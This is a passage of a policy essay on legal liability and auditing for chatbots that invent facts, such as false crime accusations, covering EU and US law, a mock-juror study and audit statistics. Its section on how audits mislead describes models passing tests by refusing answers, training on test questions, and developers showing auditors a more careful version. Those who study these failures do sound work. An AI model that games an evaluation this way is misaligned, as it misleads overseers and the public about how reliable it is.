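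### A duty to tell the truth, and new bills in Congress

All four rules depend on an injured person suing. Most of the invented citations in scientific papers may never lead to a lawsuit, although together they make the literature less reliable. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call plausible, confident output that contains inaccuracies or misleading references "careless speech", and argue that its effects on science, education and public knowledge accumulate. They find that EU law imposes only limited duties of truthfulness in particular sectors, and propose a broader legal duty for providers to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes.

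A legal duty to make models truthful would put the training method at the centre of the case, because a provider could breach it without any single answer seriously harming anyone. Deciding what counts as true would be difficult. Whether a man has a fraud conviction is a matter of record, but many questions that people ask chatbots are disputed, and a government that enforced truth could suppress unpopular views. The duty would be safest if it covered only facts that can be checked and required providers to take reasonable steps to get them right. It would then resemble a duty of care owed to the public.

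American legislators have concentrated on direct harm to third parties. In December 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The contractor is a third party and nobody intended the accusation, but he would have difficulty showing that it was an "action", a word that fits an AI agent deleting someone's files better than a chatbot answering a question. The bill also targets frontier AI, so it might not cover a home-repair chatbot built on a smaller model. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

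Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It too is mainly about harm by AI agents. Agents also dominate the European debate, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed calls for liability rules to recent incidents involving them. If these efforts succeed, people harmed by an AI agent may have better remedies than people defamed by a chatbot.

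### Would liability discourage testing?

A developer that measures its fabrication rate creates evidence for plaintiffs. Not knowing that rate can protect it when a public figure sues, because a public figure must prove actual malice. In a negligence case, however, the developer is also judged on what a reasonable developer would have found out, so in theory it gains nothing by not testing.

In practice, a developer may gain a lot by not testing. Suppose testing costs $20,000, and victims with total losses of $500,000 recover a tenth of that on average if the developer has no test results. A developer that never tests expects to pay $50,000. One that tests and then switches training recipes spends at least $120,000, even if it ignores the value of the answers its customers lose. Not testing therefore saves the developer at least $70,000, but leaves $260,000 of preventable harm.

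Courts could reverse this by presuming that a developer was careless if it did not test a widely used chatbot for an obvious risk. If victims then recovered nine-tenths of their losses, not testing would cost the developer $450,000, and testing would be cheaper. Developers would have to be able to rebut this presumption, because a small developer may have had good reasons to test something else first.

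A harder problem is that liability could discourage developers from publishing error rates. OpenAI published PersonQA results that let outsiders see how much worse o3 did than o1, while a company that publishes nothing gives its critics no such figure. *Walters* suggests that a general error rate rarely wins a case by itself, but a plaintiff's lawyer could still show it to a jury. American evidence law generally bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that owners don't put off repairs for fear of helping the other side. A legislature could likewise stop plaintiffs from using a voluntarily published error rate to prove carelessness, while still letting them show that the developer knew of a better training method and rejected it.

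### Lost answers and small developers

Even under a negligence rule, a developer might make its chatbot too cautious, because a contractor who loses work over a false accusation can sue, while a customer who never gets a true warning probably can't. Jurors will also hear from the injured contractor but not from the thousands of customers who got useful answers, and the developer's lawyers can't make evidence about those customers as vivid. Narrow precautions, such as checking accusations of crime, would reduce the risk of excessive caution.

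Another concern is the burden on small developers. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, warns that Europe may end up with high compliance costs, felt mostly by small EU firms, and weak remedies for many victims. In a draft federal statute, the policy writer Dean Ball says that differing state rules on model design and training particularly burden startups and open-source communities. His draft would create national rules for developers but preserve state common law, so it might not protect them from negligence suits.

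Hand's test already makes some allowance for a developer's size, since a chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a year may never justify a $100,000 retraining. But legal fees don't shrink in proportion to size, so a small developer could spend more proving that it acted reasonably than the contractor lost.

Open-weight developers, which publish a model's parameters for others to download, have less control after release. They cannot install a name filter on other people's copies, and they may have no logs of what those copies produced. The Future of Life Institute (2026) nevertheless says that open-weight releases should carry responsibility. For ordinary negligence, the fairest rule would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The original developer chose the training recipe and could have tested it before release, so it should answer for that choice, but not for a website that later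 fine-tunes the model and raises the fabrication rate from 12 to 25.

### Deployers and users who could have checked

Developers often say that users should check a chatbot's answers. This argument is strong when the user is a professional with a duty to check. Restrepo and colleagues emphasise that a lawyer is responsible for everything in a filing, whichever tool drafted it. They also note that several accurate paragraphs can make a reader relax just before an invented case appears, so checking only some of the citations isn't enough.

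The argument is weaker in the contractor's case because the person who failed to check was not the one harmed. The customer could have searched court records, but had little reason to spend an afternoon on it when another contractor was available. The home-repair website had more reason to check, since it invited questions about named people. It could have tested the chatbot on such questions before launch, though it could not have compared training methods.

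In its model bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says that frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and evaluation results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. It also says that they routinely use contracts with other businesses to disclaim liability. Such a contract can settle whether the developer or the website pays, but it should not limit whom the contractor can sue, because he never signed it.

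In discrimination suits over certain automated decisions, a 2026 Colorado statute divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. A court could divide fault for the contractor's loss the same way, blaming the developer for how it trained the model and the website for the missing check.

### How mock jurors divided the fault

If the contractor's case reaches a jury, ordinary people will divide the fault, and some of them may blame the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues studied this in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each person two of four invented accidents involving a $100,000 loss. In the first, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the second, a man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and also fasted on a friend's advice. In the third, a chatbot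 revealed an author's unpublished novel, and in the fourth, an AI agent deleted a shop's data.

Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Finally, participants learned some rules on compensation and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

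Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) blamed the AI at least once. Participants blamed it more often in the stories about the leaked novel (40% of responses) and the deleted data (37%), where the company had contributed to the harm, than in those about the kidnapping (16%) and the diet plan (10%). People who saw everyday AI systems as more humanlike were not clearly more likely to blame the AI.

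In 71 of the 97 responses that blamed the AI (73%), the company did not take on all of the AI's share in the next round. Some of that share went to the victim in 23 responses, to the user in 31 and to both in 17. But this can happen even when a juror keeps the other parties' blame in the same proportions. If a juror assigns 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, removing the AI and rescaling the rest gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. Compared with proportional rescaling, blame shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 responses (27%). The 27% figure is better evidence that jurors favour the company, because the 73% figure depends on the assumption that the company should bear all of the AI's fault.

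Even rescaling could be expensive for the contractor. Suppose he lost $20,000, and a juror would assign 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the customer and 20% to the chatbot. The developer owes $14,000 if it takes the chatbot's share, but $12,500 if the juror rescales. In states where each party pays only its own share, the contractor would have to recover the rest from the customer, if the customer is legally at fault at all.

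Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let a victim collect the whole award from either. The experiment found little sign that sympathetic jurors would invent fault by the company to make it pay, which is a possible objection to the proposal. After learning about a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payment, participants crossed the critical threshold in 10 of 258 responses (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. One of them raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, the level at which it would owe everything, and cited an assurance about data safety that the story never mentioned.

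These participants answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. None of the accidents involved a fabricated statement, and in all four the same company had developed and deployed the AI. The experiment therefore can't show how a jury would divide fault between the contractor's developer and the home-repair website.

That division could matter a great deal under joint and several liability. If the website went out of business, a small developer with 1% of the fault might have to pay the contractor's entire loss. The researchers acknowledge the cost to smaller companies but think stronger incentives for safety would justify it. A legislature could reduce that cost by applying the rule only to defendants with at least 51% of the fault, as in one of the versions they tested. But the contractor would then bear whatever the bankrupt website could not pay.

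## What developers should disclose and what auditors should test

A jury can compare the disputed training recipe's 25 fabrications per 1,000 answers with the other recipe's 12 only if someone measured both rates. Before the accusation against the contractor appeared, probably only the developer could have measured them. The main AI statutes in Europe and the United States require developers to document much about their models, but none requires the developer of an ordinary chatbot to publish a fabrication rate.

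### The EU AI Act

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies often build into their own products. It requires these developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation must cover how the developer trained and tested the model, and the results of its evaluation.

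Annex XI of the AI Act lists the minimum contents of a model's technical documentation. The most useful item for the contractor is a description of the key design choices in training, the reasons for them and what the model is "designed to optimise for". A reward that gives nothing for "I don't know" belongs in that description. The Act is less clear about test results, because Article 53 mentions them for every general-purpose model but Annex XI gives details only for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones.

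Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. The form recommends about 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key choices. Its sample answer describes a model trained on human preferences to make it more useful. A developer could write something similar without revealing how its training rewards or penalizes the model for declining to answer. The form has no field for evaluation results, so a developer can complete it without stating a fabrication rate.

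The operator of the home-repair website would learn even less, because the form reserves the description of training choices for the authorities. A company that builds on someone else's model is entitled to the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, such as the model's intended tasks, its size and the sources of its training data. The list doesn't include error rates, but it is a minimum, and Article 53 also says the documentation must give these companies a "good understanding" of the model's limitations. The operator could argue that these limitations include a tendency to invent convictions. The developer would probably reply that a general statement about errors is enough.

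Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model has systemic risk. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't have to either, because Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat it as the developer of a new model only if it used more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning can raise a model's fabrication rate with far less computation than that.

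The AI Act's *Article 55* also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code explains how, and was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. It lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and false content among the examples that developers should consider. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Any further risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market. Ordinary fabrication doesn't meet the first condition, because weaker models also fabricate.

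The incident rules might cover a few fabrications. Under the Code, a developer must report within 15 days if its model led to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A false murder accusation that violates data-protection law could arguably qualify, but the chapter is about systemic risk, and a developer would say that harm to one man's reputation isn't systemic.

The Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August. The office also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies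 that build on models, which the home-repair website could use if the developer refused to explain the model's limitations. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### What the EU delayed in 2026

The Act's nearest equivalent to a published fabrication rate is the accuracy level that developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must state in the instructions for use. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than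 expected. The delay doesn't affect the contractor if, as is probable, a home-repair chatbot is not high-risk. But it postpones the accuracy requirement by more than a year for systems like one that falsely describes a job applicant as a convict.

The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. It also did not postpone the rule that chatbot users must know they are dealing with a machine, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Under that rule, the contractor's customer learns that a machine is answering, but not how often its answers are false.

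The same amending law sets a more demanding rule for sexual images of real people made without their consent. It prohibits selling an AI system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has no reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The law's examples include training a model to refuse. A legislature could write a similar rule for false accusations of crime, but it would be harder to apply. A filter can often recognise a sexual image from its content, but a false accusation can be worded exactly like a true one.

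### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first American state law written specifically for the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Defamation falls outside this definition, however many people a model defames.

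The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework. A false statement about fabrication rates would fall under ordinary consumer law instead, as in the Pieces settlement. A California Assembly committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

Two of its smaller provisions could still help people like the contractor. Each report must include a way for the public to contact the developer, which would make it harder for a company to say that a complaint went to the wrong address. A developer that removes trade secrets from a report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

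New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it concentrates on catastrophic harm from the largest models, so neither law is much help to someone who wants to know how often a chatbot invents facts about private people.

### A disclosure that would help a court

A court or a buyer needs to know how often the model fabricates, how each training stage changed that rate, and how many answers users lost or gained. Part of the disclosure for the contractor's chatbot might look like this. The fabrication rates come from the running example, and the other rows are also invented.

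| Per 1,000 questions about private people | Before the last fine-tuning | After it | Other recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 10 | 25 | 12 |
| "I don't know" | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| False accusations of crime | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Fabrications with web search off | 14 | 40 | 17 |

The second row helps explain the first. The model declined 70 questions before the last fine-tuning and 20 after it, so the fine-tuning apparently taught it to answer questions it would previously have declined. The disclosure should also state in a sentence or two how the reward scored right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If the developer tried a different reward and recorded the effect, it should say so.

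The developer would need similar figures for other kinds of questions, such as medical and legal ones. It would also have to say what it counts as a fabrication, identify the model version and describe the questions. Without these figures, a regulator cannot tell whether promises like DeepSeek's have worked.

Developers already publish some of this information in system cards. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini reported both accuracy and hallucination rates on PersonQA. The older o1 model answered 47% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%, while o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. Readers need both rates to calculate that o1 abstained on 37% of questions and o3 on only 8%, if the remaining questions went unanswered.

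The August 2025 card for GPT-5 was better. OpenAI tested the models with web browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. It found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of the GPT-5 reasoning model's responses, compared with 22% of o3's. It also ran other tests with browsing on and off. Neither card reported how the rate changed from one training stage to the next, or how the reward scored "I don't know". OpenAI's 2023 chart for GPT-4 shows that developers can publish before-and-after comparisons.

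### Trade secrets and general warnings

Developers will object that competitors could learn from these disclosures. The objection is weak for the finished model's fabrication rates, because any competitor with an account can measure them. It is stronger for the rates at earlier stages and for the design of the reward, which may have taken months of expensive experiments to find. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to publish the finished model's rates and give the rest to regulators and courts in confidence. The AI Act already protects trade secrets in the documents developers hand over. California's rule on redactions would be a useful addition, because plaintiffs would know that the developer had removed something, and the full version would still exist when they sued.

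A warning under every answer seems unlikely to make people rely much less on a model, though developers may also say that it is enough because everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied heavily on a model's answers when making decisions, and notes that they may do so even when an answer is false. At 25 fabrications per 1,000 answers, someone who took the warning seriously would have to check 40 answers, on average, to find one fabrication, and few people would keep doing that for long.

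A notice beside each unsourced accusation would be much less demanding. If three in four such accusations were false, checking 20 of them would reveal about 15 fabrications. Publishing the fabrication rate for accusations would also help the home-repair website decide whether to allow questions that prompt them.

### Running the audit

An auditor should begin with the questions people really ask. The best source is a random sample of the chatbot's logs, with users' identities removed and the questions sorted by topic, such as tradesmen, prices and building rules. Questions about private people are difficult to test because the auditor has to know the correct answers. One solution is to recruit volunteers and check their records with their permission. Another is to ask about invented people. Any specific claim about an invented plumber is a fabrication, so the auditor only needs to check that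 no real plumber has that name.

Auditors need to include questions with no available answer, because a high score on answerable questions doesn't show a buyer how often a model guesses when it has no right answer to give. In Demir's test on passages from court opinions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.2% when one of the listed holdings was always right. When none was right and the model could say so, Gemini still picked a holding 38% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 86% of the time.

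The auditor should set the grading rule before seeing any answers. The rule has to cover awkward cases, such as "some sources suggest he was convicted" or a false accusation marked "10% confident". If the auditor decides these cases afterwards, the decision can easily favour whoever is paying. For the contractor's purposes, both examples should count as fabrications, since a customer could easily act on either.

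Next, the auditor puts the same questions to the chatbot that customers use and to the version from before the last fine-tuning. Everything else should match, including the standing instructions, the search tool and the setting for randomness. This comparison is possible only if the developer has kept the earlier version. Under the Code of Practice, developers of models with systemic risk must keep their evaluation records for at least ten years after release, but its record-keeping rules don't mention earlier versions of the model. A law on fabrication should require developers to keep both the records and the earlier versions, since storing a model costs very little compared with training one.

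A second program can grade most of the answers. People should then check every answer the program marks as a fabrication and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which version produced them. Two people should grade some of the same answers so the auditor can report how often they agree.

The auditor should report a range as well as a rate. For example, with 1,700 answers from each version of the contractor's chatbot, the auditor might report that the other recipe produces 13 fewer fabrications per 1,000 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 22. The developer should repeat the audit after each update that could change the model's answers. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 audits of harmless updates will show a difference that isn't there, so the auditor should test a surprising result again before anyone sues over it.

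Much of this is already in the Safety & Security Chapter. Its examples of good evaluation practice include using large enough samples, measuring statistical power, keeping test questions out of the training data and reporting how much human graders agree. The European Commission published these standards for assessing catastrophic dangers, but they would work equally well for testing whether models make false statements about tradesmen.

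### How many answers the auditor needs

The number of answers depends on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. A common formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is

answers per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 2.5% and 1.2%, the bracket is 0.0244 + 0.0119, or about 0.0362, and the squared difference is 0.000169. The required sample is about 1,700 per model, and the auditor would expect roughly 42 fabrications from one version and 20 from the other.

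With 1,000 answers per model, the auditor would miss the difference about four times in ten. Raising the chance of detection from 80% to 90% takes about 2,250 answers per model. A narrower question requires even more. To tell a rate of 3 false accusations in 100 answers from a rate of 2 in 100, the auditor needs about 3,800 answers of that type from each model.

Asking both models the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose 6 of the 12 fabrications per 1,000 occur on questions where the other version also fabricates. The auditor can then ignore questions on which both versions give the same result and count only those on which they differ. About 1,160 questions would be enough. But asking ten questions about each person increases the number needed, because a model that confuses a man with a namesake once will probably do it again. The auditor should count those ten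 answers as fewer than ten independent ones.

A sample of 1,700 answers is enough to show that the developer chose the worse training recipe, which is what the contractor needs to prove about the developer's conduct. To prove causation, he would need roughly 280,000 answers from each version to be confident that the choice more than doubled the fabrication rate.

### How audits mislead

A developer may have trained the model on the test questions, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contained them. If the model has learned the answers to 30% of the questions, a true rate of 25 fabrications per 1,000 will be measured as 17.5. A newer version may then seem safer than an older one only because the questions became public in between. Auditors can keep their questions secret and replace some each time. They can also test for leaks, as Demir did by changing or removing the case names and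 citations in his passages. He found that the models knew much of the case law but did not depend on that knowledge. The Code of Practice sensibly bars developers from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test questions without permission.

Errors in grading can do more damage than they appear to. Suppose the grading program catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of sound answers. It will report about 30 fabrications per 1,000 answers for the disputed recipe and 19 for the other. The difference has barely changed, but the probability of causation based on the reported rates falls from 52% to about 35%, and the contractor loses. The false alarms cause this, because sound answers are so common that 1% of them adds nearly ten to both counts. An auditor who has measured the program's mistakes can correct for them:

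true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the disputed recipe, that is (0.02975 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), which gives back 2.5%. The correction fails if the program makes different mistakes on different models. A program that tends to accept confidently worded claims might catch 80% of one version's fabrications and only 40% of the other's, so people have to check a sample from each. OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports that people agreed with its grading program 75% of the time on whether a claim was true, and that the program was often right when they disagreed. A judge would want to see those cases.

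A model can also pass the test by refusing to answer questions. If the contractor's chatbot declined half of all questions at random, its fabrication rate would fall from 25 to 12.5 per 1,000 questions, almost as low as the other recipe's, but users would lose nearly 500 sound answers. The auditor should therefore also calculate the rate among answered questions. In the disclosure above, that rate is 25.5 per 1,000 under the disputed recipe and 13.0 under the other. If the other recipe's 60 additional refusals were random, they would have lowered the overall rate only to 23.5, so the model trained with it must be declining more of the questions it would have answered with fabrications, answering more accurately, or both.

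The audited version of a model sometimes differs from the one customers use. Hu and colleagues turned off web search in all their tests, which suited their study of how models reason, but an audit of a chatbot that searches should leave it on. A deployer may also change the standing instructions after the audit, or a developer may give a known auditor a more careful version. Auditors can reduce these risks by using ordinary customer accounts, spreading the questions over several weeks and comparing the results with a sample of real conversations.

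A developer that commissions several audits can publish only the best result. If a model's true rate is 25 fabrications per 1,000 answers and ten audits each test 1,700 answers, the lowest measured rate would be about 19 per 1,000 on average. Registering each audit before it starts would prevent this, because outsiders could see how many results were missing.

### Who should order, pay for and see an audit

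Supporters of voluntary audits argue that buyers will reward developers that publish good results and distrust those that publish nothing. That incentive may work for hospitals and law firms, which can demand figures before they sign a contract. It works badly for the contractor, who buys nothing from the developer and so cannot reward it for protecting him. A developer may also prefer not to measure its fabrication rate if plaintiffs can use the result.

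The main argument against compulsory audits is their fixed cost. Running the models is cheap. Demir paid between 7 and 66 cents per 1,000 questions for the text-writing models, although they gave only one-letter answers. Checking the answers costs much more. If a person needs ten minutes for each of 3,400 answers, the work takes about 570 hours, or $34,000 at $60 an hour. A developer whose chatbot gives 100 million answers a year could easily afford that. For a chatbot that gives 100,000, the cost would be 34 cents an answer. A grading program would reduce the cost but not eliminate it.

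A law should therefore require audits only above a certain level of use, and only for questions where fabrications do serious harm, such as those about named people, medicine and law. The computing thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 would be a poor guide, because a small model on a popular website can produce more false accusations than a huge one that only programmers use. Below that level of use, audits could stay voluntary, and courts could accept a good audit as evidence of care without treating it as a complete defence.

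The developer should pay for the audit, since it profits from the chatbot and can spread the cost over its customers, but it should not choose the auditor. The Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer, yet the developer still appoints them. An auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could collect a fee from each developer and assign auditors itself, though this would take some staff time and might be slower. If a deployer changes the instructions or fine-tunes the model, it should pay for a new test of what it changed.

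The public should see the finished model's fabrication rates by type of question, with confidence intervals and abstentions. Deployers should also get the results with search on and off, and enough detail to repeat the test on their own websites. Regulators should see everything, including the comparison of training stages. The contractor would need that comparison only once he had a claim, and a court could then order the developer to disclose it to his lawyers and experts without making it public.
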